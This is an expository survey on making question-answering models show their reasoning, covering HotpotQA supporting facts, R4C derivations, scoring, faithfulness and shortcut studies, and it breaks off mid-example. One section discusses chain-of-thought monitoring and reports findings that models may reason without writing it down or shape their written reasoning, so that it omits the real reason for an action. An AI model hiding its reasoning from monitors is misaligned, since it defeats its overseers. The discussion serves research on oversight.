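# Requiring question-answering models to show their reasoning: chains, derivation steps and whether they can be checked

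## What it means to ask a question-answering model for its reasoning

A question-answering model takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, drawn either from text supplied with the question or from what the model learned in training. For a long time researchers scored such models mainly on their answers. From about 2018 several groups began to require models to output the reasoning that supports the answer as well. This reasoning has ranged from a few highlighted sentences to a formal proof, and people have wanted it for different purposes.

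*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) opens with an example question about the Seattle rock band Mother Love Bone: to which band had the member who died shortly before the release of its album *Apple* previously belonged? The answer is Malfunkshun. The question is printed with two Wikipedia paragraphs, eight sentences in all. Sentences 1 to 3 are about *Return to Olympus*, Malfunkshun's only album, and mention that the group's late singer, Andrew Wood, was "later of Mother Love Bone". Sentences 4 to 8 are about Mother Love Bone and Wood's death a few days before *Apple* was due. A careful reader needs both paragraphs, because the name Malfunkshun occurs only in the album paragraph and the title *Apple* only in the band paragraph.

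A system could answer only "Malfunkshun". If it must also show its reasoning, the simplest way is to mark the sentences that contain the evidence, called the *supporting facts*. In this case, the dataset lists sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 as supporting facts.

A finer output is a *derivation*, a minimal set of short statements, each taken from the sources or inferred from them, that justifies the answer. Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019), in *R4C*, reuse the Mother Love Bone question and write each derivation step as a triple of entity, relation and entity:

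- Andrew Wood | is a member of | Mother Love Bone
- Andrew Wood | died just before the release of | *Apple*
- Andrew Wood | is lead singer of | Malfunkshun
- Malfunkshun | is | a rock band
- Malfunkshun | is former of | Mother Love Bone

The last step is clumsy English, and it depends entirely on the words "later of" in sentence 2. Still, the list leaves out unneeded facts that the marked sentences include. Sentence 1 states both that *Return to Olympus* is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band, but the reasoning uses only the fact about the band.

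The system could instead write a paragraph, such as "The member of Mother Love Bone who died just before *Apple* was released was Andrew Wood. He had earlier sung for Malfunkshun, so the band in question is Malfunkshun." This is *free-form reasoning*, which most people now call chain of thought. It has no fixed units, and it can digress, repeat itself or skip a step.

### The HotpotQA task

The Mother Love Bone question is a *multi-hop question*, which means that answering it requires combining two or more separately stated facts. To collect such questions, Yang and colleagues followed hyperlinks between Wikipedia articles and showed the opening paragraphs of two linked articles to crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. The workers wrote a question that needed both paragraphs, gave the answer, and marked the sentences they had relied on. Other questions ask for a comparison,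 such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more basketball teams. The researchers collected 112,779 questions. When they sorted 100 of the harder ones by hand, they found that 6 needed only one paragraph and 2 had no answer in the text.

In the standard version of the task a system receives ten paragraphs, the two that the worker saw and eight others that a search engine retrieved as distractors. (A harder version supplies the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.) It must return the answer and the supporting facts. Yang and colleagues score both by F1, the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the output that is right, and recall, the share of the reference that the system found. Suppose a system marks only sentences 1, 2 and 7 for the Mother Love Bone question:

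precision = 3/3 = 1.00; recall = 3/5 = 0.60

F1 = 2 × 1.00 × 0.60 / (1.00 + 0.60) = 0.75

Those three sentences are enough for a reader to get to Malfunkshun. A system that marks 1, 2, 4 and 6 scores higher, 0.89, although it omits the only sentence that mentions *Apple*. F1 measures overlap with a reference explanation, in this case the sentences one crowd worker chose, and not whether the marked sentences support the answer. The team's 2018 baseline model averaged 67 percent on supporting facts and 59 percent on answers. Its joint score, which is high only when the answer and sentences are both right, was 41 percent, compared with 83 percent for a crowd worker on a sample of the questions.

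Workers agreed less with each other on supporting facts than on answers, perhaps, as Yang and colleagues suggest, because choosing evidence is a more subjective task. *Annotator agreement* matters for everything that rests on human labels, and the raw percentage can mislead when one label dominates. Suppose two judges each approve 95 percent of a set of explanations. If they handed out their labels at random in that proportion, they would still agree on 90.5 percent of the cases (0.95² + 0.05²). If they actually agree on 93 percent, the statistic kappa, which corrects for chance, comes to

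kappa = (0.930 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.26

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea and allows for any number of judges. R4C has a case much like this one: most judges found 95.2 percent of the derivations sufficient for answering the question, yet alpha was only 0.263. Such a value need not mean that many of the explanations were bad. It means that the judges seldom picked out the same bad ones.

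### Evidence for an answer, or an account of how the model reached it

The marked sentences, the triples and the paragraph all support the answer Malfunkshun, but none of them by itself shows how the model arrived at it. *Attentive Explanations* (2016) had already made this distinction for image models, with the example of a model that labels a photograph as skiing. A *justification* cites evidence for the label, in this case that the person is on a snowy hill and wearing skis. An *introspective explanation* describes how the model decided, for instance by identifying the region of the picture it relied on. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, likewise treats a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made.

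A justification can be tested without examining the model's internals. In *Commonsense Justification for Action Explanation*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2018) had a system pick out facts about an image, such as that a bottle is near a mouth, and asked people who could not see the image to guess the action from those facts alone. The evidence counted as good if it led people to the same label the system had given, whether or not it had produced the system's label.

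The first draft of the R4C paper, which circulated in 2019 under the name RC-QED, adopted this distinction but changed it somewhat. As *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) restates it, a mere collection of supporting facts is a justification, while a derivation of the answer is introspective. "Introspective" is too strong a word here, because crowd workers wrote the reference derivations from the articles, without seeing any model at work. A model that reproduces one has shown that it can assemble a good argument for the answer, but not whether it used that argument. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* adds that one must still consider faithfulness. The later version of R4C describes derivations as explanations that "justify" answers, but it still aims to evaluate a system's "internal reasoning".

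### Valid, faithful, checkable

Three properties of an explanation are easily confused. An explanation is *valid* if its steps support the answer, regardless of who or what produced them. It is *faithful* if it reports what determined the model's answer. It is *checkable* if a person or program other than the model can establish from it whether the steps hold and the answer follows.

An invented example shows that an explanation can be valid and checkable without being faithful to how the model chose its answer. A model is asked which of two towns, Arnby or Selmoor, has the older town hall, and the source text dates Arnby's to 1871 and Selmoor's to 1904. In training, the model learned to choose whichever town the question lists first, so it answers Arnby. It then writes that 1871 is earlier than 1904. This explanation is valid, and anyone with the text can check it, but it is unfaithful,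 because the model would have answered Selmoor if the names had been in the other order. The explanation "Arnby, because the question lists it first" would have been faithful, but it would have given no reason to believe the answer. If the model had cited "the county records" without giving a date or saying which records, the explanation might have been right, but a reader could not have checked it.

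Validity depends on *entailment*, which means that a conclusion follows from its premises, but researchers use the word in two senses. *Learning to Explain* (Jhamtani and Clark, 2020) uses human judgement: a set of sentences entails a conclusion if a person would reasonably draw it from them. In formal logic, which is stricter, premises entail a conclusion only if no possible situation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. The Mother Love Bone derivation easily meets the human standard, but it fails the formal one until someone adds rules that readers supply without noticing, such as that a band's lead singer is one of its members. Human judgement suits ordinary prose, but judges can disagree. A computer can check formal entailment once someone has put the sentences and the unstated rules into logical notation. Under either standard, the steps must also be true, or at least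 agree with the sources, to support an answer, although logical validity doesn't require this.

Faithfulness is harder to establish, because readers cannot determine it from the explanation alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A text generator trained on human explanations can produce a convincing account of a model's decision, but that account may not match what the model did. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They warn of a judge in court who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning.

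An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights than without them, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system decided. Since any explanation simplifies what it explains, they argue for measuring how faithful it is, perhaps separately for each model and task, instead of classifying it as faithful or unfaithful.

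### Why anyone requires explanations

One reason to ask a model for its reasoning is to catch right answers that it reached by a shortcut. A system that picked the band whose singer was "later of Mother Love Bone" would answer Malfunkshun without establishing who died before *Apple* was released. Inoue and colleagues mention a cruder shortcut, which is to return a person's name if the question begins with "Who".

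Even when no shortcut is known, checking the steps can reveal errors that don't show in the answer. In *Analysis of LLM’s “Spurious” Correct Answers*, Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, write triples along with its answers, and checked the triples by hand. On the worst of three datasets, 31 percent of the correct answers came with a wrong derivation. Asked where Ernest Gottlieb's father was born, GPT-4 named the father as Leopold instead of Augustus but still gave the right town, Dessau. Most of the errors occurred in comparisons, where a wrong fact may not change the answer. GPT-4 put Ivan Foster's birth in 1934 instead of 1943, but Ian Paisley, born in 1926, was older either way. Ishii and colleagues assume that the triples are the model's reasoning, and they acknowledge that this still needs testing. Without that assumption, their result shows only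 that GPT-4 gave invalid arguments for some of its correct answers.

Users have their own reasons for wanting to see the steps. Jhamtani and Clark point out that when an answer depends on several facts, a chain of reasoning can help a user assess whether it is right. In tutoring, the explanation is much of what the student wants. For these purposes, a valid and checkable explanation may well be enough, even if the model reached its answer another way.

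A model's reasoning is useful for oversight only to the extent that it reflects what drives the model. A sound argument for a harmless-looking action doesn't help if it leaves out the real reason for the action. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when AI systems "think" in human language, developers can read that text for signs of an intent to misbehave, though some misbehaviour will slip through. Despite these limits, it is now common for a second language model to review an AI agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

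Reasoning steps are easier to get than they were in 2018, when researchers had to pay people to mark sentences and then train a model to predict the marks. Current reasoning models write at length before they answer, by default. It is still unclear how useful this text is. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little ability to shape their written reasoning on purpose, and presented this as good news. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had less reassuring results. It reported that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they do write. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains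 of thought.

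## Tests of systems that only point to supporting sentences

Marking supporting facts is an easy way to get an explanation from a question-answering system. HotpotQA's crowd workers marked the supporting sentences for every question as they wrote it. A program can score a system's output by comparing its list of sentence numbers with the workers' list. A system that can only select sentences cannot invent a fact, and a reader can look up each sentence in a named Wikipedia article. Derivations take far more work to collect. Inoue and colleagues paid people to write them for R4C and covered 4,588 questions, about 4 percent of HotpotQA.

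From 2019 onwards, however, several groups ran tests suggesting that the marked sentences are a poor guide to whether a system can reason, and sometimes a poor explanation for the reader.

### Too much in a sentence, or too little

Sentence 1 of the Mother Love Bone example contains one fact that the argument needs and one that it doesn't, but a system that marks the sentence gets the same credit whichever fact it picked up. To see how much work remains after a system finds the right sentences, Inoue and colleagues ran two simple programs on the supporting sentences and compared the output with derivations people had written. One program extracted every relation it could find, and its precision was only 11 percent because most of what the sentences contain plays no part in the argument. The other kept little more than each sentence's main verb and the phrase after it, and reached an F1 of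 55 percent. New derivations by qualified workers scored 76 percent.

A supporting sentence can also lack information the reader needs. *Summarize-then-Answer* (Inoue, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) uses the example "Charlie Rowe plays Billy Costa in a film based on what novel?" One of the two supporting sentences begins "His film roles include", but the explanation doesn't identify whose roles these are. The two sentences total 77 words, while a rewritten version with the names filled in has 21.

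The same team showed crowd workers explanations without the surrounding paragraphs and asked whether they could answer from them. The workers found HotpotQA's own supporting facts sufficient in 68 to 72 percent of cases, depending on the sample, compared with 90 percent for R4C's derivations. Each figure rests on 100 explanations, and agreement between workers was only fair (an alpha of about 0.3). The researchers read the explanations judged insufficient and found that every one contained the answer but lacked context, such as the person a pronoun referred to. An interface could fix much of this by displaying the whole paragraph, though users would then have more to read.

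### A list of sentences has no argument in it

The marked sentences also don't show how the facts combine. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, point out that marking is a yes-or-no decision about each sentence, which they consider incapable of testing inference. Their example asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The supporting facts are sentence 3, which names his parents, and sentence 5, which names his father's parents. Their dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, adds two triples: the 6th Earl is the father of the 7th, and the 5th Earl is the father of the 6th. The answer then follows by a rule:

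father(a, b) ∧ father(b, c) ⇒ grandfather(a, c)

Here father(a, b) means that the father of a is b. The triples make the two relations explicit and leave out the mothers, dates and titles. They don't state the rule, so the reader has to supply the last step.

HotpotQA does not even give the order of the steps. To test models on chains of passages, *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?* (2019) had to guess the order. If only one of the two supporting passages contained the answer, it put that passage last.

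*Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models reason better when they must also output relations, written as triples. The team trained a model to predict answers, supporting sentences and triples together, which improved its answers slightly, from 77.9 to 79.4 F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Joint training also made the model less dependent on sentence position. Supporting facts tend to be in the first sentence of a paragraph, a pattern that a model can exploit without understanding the text, and inserting irrelevant sentences hurt the jointly trained model less than one trained on answers alone. But joint training did not help when the team asked for an intermediate fact directly, such as who the father of Joan of Valois was, or changed "born first" to "born later" in a question. A model can therefore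 learn to produce the right triples without being able to use them to answer a closely related question.

### Answering without combining anything

A more damaging objection is that many multi-hop questions need only one hop. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained a version of BERT, a 2018 language model, to process each of the ten paragraphs given with a HotpotQA question separately, so it couldn't connect two paragraphs. For each paragraph it produced an answer and a score for "no answer here", and the system returned the answer from the paragraph with the lowest such score. It reached 67.1 F1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the public leaderboard at the time.

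One question asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala was established to protect. The reader is meant to learn first that the reserve protects the bonobo, and then that the bonobo used to be called the "pygmy chimpanzee". However, only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer without reading about the reserve.

People can do this too. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a shared entity. With all ten paragraphs the students scored 87.4 F1. Another group, who did not see one of the two needed paragraphs, scored 82.1. The researchers then sorted 100 such questions by hand:

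- 27 needed both paragraphs.
- 35 were easy because the distractors were weak, as with the bonobo.
- 26 contained redundant conditions. One describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures at length, although the company had only one founder.
- 8 had all the needed information in one place.
- The remaining 4 had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

Harder distractors helped only partly. When Min and colleagues chose paragraphs that fooled the single-paragraph model, its F1 score fell to 46.8, but retraining on such paragraphs brought it back to 60.1. The model did much worse when it had to search all of Wikipedia (about 38 F1), though they attribute much of that to the search engine failing to find the right paragraphs. It was also near chance on questions that require comparing two dates or quantities, so the problem doesn't affect all of HotpotQA equally.

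Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scores each sentence against the question, without seeing the others, and picks the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked correctly for 57 percent of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5 percent for random picks. For example, one question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The model needs only the sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", which shares most of its words with the question. Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, so 57 percent is a rough and perhaps generous estimate of how many questions the model could answer this way. On WikiHop, a multiple-choice dataset, a model that saw only the question and the options got 59.7 percent right, compared with 64.8 percent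 for the best published system in their comparison.

These experiments show that shortcuts exist, but not how much ordinary models rely on them, since a model that sees all ten paragraphs might connect them properly even when it doesn't need to. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) devised a test of this reliance that can be applied to any model. They define *disconnected reasoning* as handling the supporting facts separately and then merging the results. Their example asks for a country that became independent when the cold war started. A model that connects the facts finds the year 1947 in the sentence about the cold war and uses it to select the sentence about India. A model that uses disconnected reasoning looks for a sentence about the cold war and, separately, for any sentence with a date of independence. If the text has only one of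 each, this model also returns India and both correct supporting facts.

For a question with two supporting paragraphs, the test works as follows:

1. Remove the first supporting paragraph and run the model.
2. Put it back, remove the second and run the model again.
3. Keep whichever of the two answers the model was more confident in, and take the union of the sentences it marked.

If the merged output is right, the model didn't need to see the two paragraphs together. With n supporting paragraphs, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split them into two groups (seven for four paragraphs), and the test counts the question as cheatable if any split works. XLNet, a strong language model at the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA answers, and disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 points of that. The much simpler 2018 baseline had roughly as many points left over, so the field's apparent progress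 had come mostly from better shortcuts.

Marking supporting facts turned out to be no less vulnerable to shortcuts than answering. When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the split-up contexts, its merged output scored 91.2 F1 at picking the supporting paragraphs and 75.7 at picking the sentences. HotpotQA's original baseline scored 67 on sentences with access to all the paragraphs. XLNet is a better model, but the comparison still shows that a system can get a respectable explanation score without ever seeing both halves of the argument together.

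Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the test. A model that has already learned when the cold war began can properly connect that fact to India even with the sentence missing, but the test will count this as cheating. To reduce cheating on the dataset itself, they added versions of each question with a supporting paragraph removed, and gave credit only if the model also identified those versions as lacking the evidence. This lowered the score available through disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7.

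### Current models still answer when evidence is missing

The models in these experiments are long obsolete, and their shortcuts came largely from the way the datasets were built. Current models have another shortcut, which is to recall what they learned from Wikipedia in training. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max by deleting the text for one reasoning step at a time. For each question a model got right, they recorded the share of deletions after which it no longer gave the right answer. A two-step question scores one half if only one of the deletions has this effect. They call the average over questions the *behavioral necessity rate*.

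On 300 HotpotQA questions the rate was 16.6 percent, so the answer stayed correct after about five out of six deletions. Accuracy fell from 81.2 percent with the full text to 69.7 percent with a step missing. It was 81.5 percent when the same amount of background text was deleted instead, so the drop came from losing the evidence. The rate was 27.4 percent on MuSiQue, a dataset designed to prevent disconnected reasoning.

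Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions. They replaced the entities with invented ones so that models could not rely on memory, and for every step they added a plausible wrong choice that leads to a complete but wrong answer. For example, if a question concerns a manuscript by Evan Hale's son, the text also describes one by Hale's nephew, in a different museum. The rate rose to 94.4 percent, while the models still answered 68.5 to 83.5 percent of the questions correctly with the full text. So current models can combine facts when they have to, but the older datasets mostly don't require it, and a correct answer there is weak evidence that they did.

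Memory is only part of the explanation. For *NeoQA* (2025), Glockner, Jiang and colleagues had a language model write news articles about fictional events, which no model could have seen in training. When a needed article was missing, models often guessed an answer by shortcut, although "unanswerable" was one of the options. In *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025), researchers removed the document for the first step and separately checked whether the model knew the missing fact. When it did not, accuracy generally fell, but it rose for fine-tuned models on four-step questions. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models reason internally, describes models that jump straight from the first entity in a question to the last, and reports that performance drops by nearly a factor of three without such links.

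For explanations, the consequence is that a marked sentence may be perfectly good evidence and yet have had no effect on the answer.

### When the answer and its explanation come apart

The 2018 baseline and most of its successors made this gap likely because they predicted the answer and the supporting facts through separate output layers. Training rewarded each prediction for matching its own reference but did not require the two to be consistent. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, inspected the outputs of two such models and found two kinds of failure: *silent facts*, which are sentences the model uses but does not mark as supporting, and *unused facts*, which it marks although they have nothing to do with its answer.

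In one example, the model answers correctly and marks two sentences, one of which is in the two-sentence reference. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.5, but the explanation is useless for checking the answer because it omits the sentence that contains the answer. F1 can also be too low. If a model answers wrongly and marks exactly the sentences that led to the error, a user could spot the mistake immediately, yet the explanation can score zero because the reference explains a different answer.

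Schuff and colleagues proposed two scores that need no reference. The *fact-removal score*, FARM, measures how often the answer changes when one removes up to k sentences that the model marked, compared with up to k that it did not mark:

FARM(k) = c_rel(k) / (1 + c_irr(k))

Here c_rel(k) is the share of answers that change after removing marked sentences, and c_irr(k) is the share that change after removing unmarked ones. For a 2019 model by Qi and colleagues, with k = 4, these shares were 77.06 and 16.39 percent:

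FARM(4) = 0.7706 / 1.1639 = 0.66

The *answer-location score*, LocA, checks whether the answer appears in a marked sentence:

LocA = I / (A + O)

A is the number of answers, I the number inside marked sentences and O the number in unmarked ones. (Some answers are in neither group, for instance because they come from an article's title.) Per 100 answers, the 2019 model had 67.48 inside and 11.55 outside:

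LocA = 67.48 / (100 + 11.55) = 0.60

A model whose answer changes no matter what one removes still gets a FARM of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. A model can also avoid any LocA penalty by marking every sentence, because its answer then can't fall outside the marked sentences. Neither score measures whether the answer follows from the marked sentences.

Schuff and colleagues built a *select-and-forget* model to tie answers and explanations together. It predicts which sentences are relevant, then sets its internal representation of all the others to zero before looking for the answer. The share of answers outside the marked sentences dropped from 11.6 to 1.5 percent, but answer F1 also fell by almost four points. The forgetting is incomplete, since removing sentences that the model had not marked still changed 13.9 percent of its answers, perhaps because those sentences affect how it represents and selects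 the others. A second model has the old design, but its training adds a penalty (a *regularizer*) that depends on whether the answer and explanation are both right, both wrong or mismatched.

They then tested the explanations on 40 people. Each saw 25 HotpotQA questions with answers and explanations from one of four conditions (the 2019 model, the two new models and the human reference) and judged whether each answer was correct. The table compares the three models, and its last two columns show changes relative to the 2019 model.

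| Model | Joint F1 | FARM(4) | LocA | Correct judgements | Wrong answers accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 model | 52.5 | 66.2 | 60.5 | baseline | baseline |
| Select and forget | 50.7 | 75.5 | 70.6 | +9.2 points | −9.3 points |
| With regularizer | 49.7 | 73.3 | 67.9 | +10.8 points | −6.4 points |

HotpotQA ranks systems by joint F1, which on this evidence would have put first the model whose users were worst at telling right answers from wrong ones. FARM(4) and LocA correctly ranked the models by how well their users avoided accepting wrong answers.

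The study is small, with about ten people per condition. Participants also judged different sets of answers, so part of the effect may come from the answers rather than the explanations. The case against F1 is even weaker, because it depends on whether each score ranks the conditions in the same order as each human measure. The study had four conditions, but the reported matches hold only among the three models. (The human reference has perfect F1 and no false acceptances, so including it would break the reported match between high answer F1 and many false acceptances.) Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so any score has a one-in-three chance of exactly matching or exactly reversing a given human measure. Recall of supporting facts, a very ordinary score, ranked the models in the same order as correct judgements did, while FARM(4) and LocA did not. Marking more of the needed sentences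 may simply have helped people, even if some unneeded sentences were marked too. Larger studies of readers came later.

### Tests of sufficient evidence have shortcuts too

Several of these studies remove evidence and check whether the model's output changes. Another way to check explanations is to ask a model directly whether a set of passages is enough to answer a question. But someone has to produce the insufficient sets, usually by editing good ones, and the edits can reveal which sets are insufficient. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much the edits reveal.

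Their main test used 2,214 pairs made from HotpotQA questions. Each pair contains the original set of passages and a copy in which the researchers broke the chain by replacing the entity that links the two supporting passages, but only in the later one. A scorer should rate the intact set higher. They measured AUC, which here is the share of pairs ranked correctly, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. The 11 systems they evaluated scored between 0.732 and 0.998.

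A scorer that does not use the chain got 0.997. It uses a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to rate how probable each passage's text is separately, then adds up the results. An unfamiliar name in a fluent Wikipedia paragraph makes the text less probable, and this was enough to identify the broken set almost every time. Deleting a passage instead of editing it leaves an even more obvious trace. On MuSiQue, a classifier that used only surface features, such as length and word overlap with the question, reached 0.922 when one step was missing.

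Han and colleagues tried to cancel the trace left by editing by using two replacement names, Y and Z. The chain is intact if both passages use the same name and broken if one uses Y and the other Z. Every edited passage then appears equally often in intact and broken sets, so a scorer that judges passages separately gains no advantage. The 11 systems scored from 0.308 to 0.484 on a scale from 0, meaning no sensitivity to the link, to a maximum of 0.5, so they were evidently responding to more than the edits. However, a program that only checks whether the linking name in the earlier passage equals the title of the later one scored the full 0.5. Matching two names is part of following a chain, but it falls well short of working out what the passages imply.

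The team classes this experiment as exploratory because they had already seen scores for some of the same material, and the HotpotQA records are not public. The single-passage scorer's result is still hard to dismiss, because one such scorer is enough to show that a system can get a near-perfect result on this kind of test without reasoning across passages. Han and colleagues recommend that such tests include sets in which the text is edited but the chain is intact, so that a system that only detects editing will fail on them.

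## Derivation steps written by crowd workers

Marked sentences leave the reader to work out the argument, so the obvious remedy is to pay people to write it down. Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui did this in *RC-QED* (2019), the first draft of R4C, for 12,000 questions from the multiple-choice dataset WikiHop. A WikiHop question is a triple with its last part missing, such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, ?), taken from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. According to *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (2017), the dataset leaves out questions whose answer appears explicitly in the Wikipedia article about the item, so a reader should need at least one more article.

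### RC-QED: a bonus for short steps

Inoue and colleagues filled in the correct answer, turned the result into a statement such as "Nur reactor is in Algeria", and showed it to workers along with the linked articles. The task had three parts:

1. Judge from the articles alone whether the statement is true, likely or unsure.
2. If it is true or likely, mark the sentences that support it.
3. Edit those sentences, which the screen copies into text boxes, into short steps. Replace pronouns with names and add no outside knowledge.

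Workers earned 20 cents per task, plus 6 cents if they chose "true" or "likely", which required more writing. They could earn another 14 cents depending on a score at the top of the screen, which updated as they typed and was higher for shorter steps. The finished derivations were about half as long as the sentences they came from.

Three workers handled each statement, and 7,320 of the 36,000 responses were "unsure". Three other workers then rated each of 300 sampled derivations on a four-point scale, where 4 means yes and 3 means likely.

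| Steps in derivation | Responses | Do the steps lead to the statement? | Does each step follow from its article? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,468 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 15,158 | 2.8 | 3.8, 3.7 |
| 3 | 9,054 | 2.3 | 3.9, 3.8, 3.8 |

Longer derivations were clearly worse at reaching the statement, although their individual steps look sound. The last column somewhat overstates how sound those steps are, because judges rated the steps only if they had already given the whole derivation a 3 or 4. Judges got a bonus for finding a flaw, which may have made them harsh, but the bonus applied to short and long derivations alike. The judges' agreement was modest (alpha of 0.300).

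In 45.3 percent of the 294 judgements on three-step derivations, the judge reported a missing step. One derivation was meant to show that Kouvola is in Kymenlaakso, a region of Finland. Its steps were that Kouvola is in Helsinki, that Helsinki is in the region of Uusimaa, and that Uusimaa borders Kymenlaakso. A judge proposed the missing step "Uusimaa is in Kymenlaakso", but this contradicts the third step, since a region doesn't lie inside its neighbour. The mistake is in the first step, because Kouvola and Helsinki are separate cities.

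Another worker had to justify the statement that the Grigorovich DI-3, a Soviet aeroplane of the 1930s, is a military aircraft. The worker wrote that the DI-3 is comparable to the Polikarpov I-5, that the I-5 was retired and the Ilyushin Il-2 became available, and that the Il-2's successor is a military aircraft. Each step has some basis in its article, but together they don't show that the DI-3 is a military aircraft. The first article describes the DI-3 as a two-seat fighter, which would have been enough to justify the statement.

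The task's design makes chains like this more likely. WikiHop collects its articles by following hyperlinks from the question's entity to the answer, and a link between two articles does not guarantee that they imply the relation in the question. The workers also saw the correct answer from the start, and they earned more for defending it than for admitting doubt.

Inoue and colleagues labelled a question unanswerable and discarded all its derivations if any of the three workers was unsure. This affected 5,431 of 11,972 questions, and they may have discarded many sound derivations. When they inspected the ten worst disagreements about the number of steps, seven were between workers who were unsure and workers who had written a derivation, and in six of those seven the workers who had written a derivation were right.

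### R4C: triples from workers who passed a test

For R4C, the team switched to HotpotQA. A person had written each of its questions from two paragraphs, so a chain of reasoning to the answer was more likely to exist. The team also set workers a qualification test, which 45 of 256 passed, and had them write derivation steps as triples instead of free-form sentences.

Workers saw the question and the two articles with the important sentences highlighted. They chose an answer first and then wrote the triples, linking each one to a sentence. The instructions use the example "When is Barack Obama's wife's birthday?" A good response has two steps: Barack Obama's wife is Michelle Obama, and Michelle Obama was born on January 17, 1964. Giving only the second step is not acceptable under the instructions, and workers are told that a connection obvious to people is not obvious to an AI. The last part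 of a triple also cannot be "on January 17, 1964", because the preposition belongs to the relation.

The dataset has three derivations for each of 4,588 questions, or 13,764 in all. Judges found 95.2 percent of the derivations sufficient, compared with 90 percent in the later check for *Summarize-then-Answer*. The later check was stricter because Inoue and colleagues counted a worker's approval only if that worker also gave the correct answer.

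The R4C team also had individual steps checked, and 48 of 50 followed from their source. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 87 to 99 percent. Small error rates also add up over a derivation. If 96 percent of steps are sound and errors are independent, about 88 percent of three-step derivations have no unsound step (0.96³ = 0.885).

Some of the published examples are less precise than one would expect from these figures. One question asks in what "New York city" the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. The source describes the director, Adriana Trigiani, as "based in Greenwich Village", but the worker's triple gives the relation as "is from", which means something different, although the answer is the same. Another question asks whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Its derivation states that one is an American director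 and the other was an American filmmaker, but doesn't compare their nationalities.

### Scoring a derivation against three references

Two people rarely write the same triples, so a program can't simply count exact matches. R4C compares phrases by edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one phrase into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer phrase gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

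s(x, y) = 1 − edits(x, y) / length of the longer phrase

The similarity of two steps is the average similarity of the three corresponding parts of their triples. The program then pairs output steps with reference steps to maximize the total similarity. Each step can belong to only one pair, so a system cannot earn credit repeatedly for the same fact.

In the paper's example, a system outputs three steps and the reference has five. The best pairing has similarities of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8, a total of 1.9:

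precision = 1.9 / 3 = 0.633

recall = 1.9 / 5 = 0.380

F1 = 2 × 0.633 × 0.380 / (0.633 + 0.380) = 0.475

The program repeats this for all three references and keeps the best result, because one worker may use two steps where another uses four, and a system shouldn't lose points for resembling the shorter derivation.

Even so, people don't score close to 100. Their F1 of 75.6 was measured against three references, and it falls to 69.0 with only one. A fourth would probably raise it again, so part of the gap reflects differences in wording rather than mistakes. Of the two simple programs described earlier, the one that extracts every relation scored only 16.5. The other scored 55.4, nearly three quarters of the human score, by shortening sentences, which involves little reasoning.

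Edit distance is also blind to meaning. Take the earls from the previous section, and suppose the reference step is:

- John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter | is the father of | John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter

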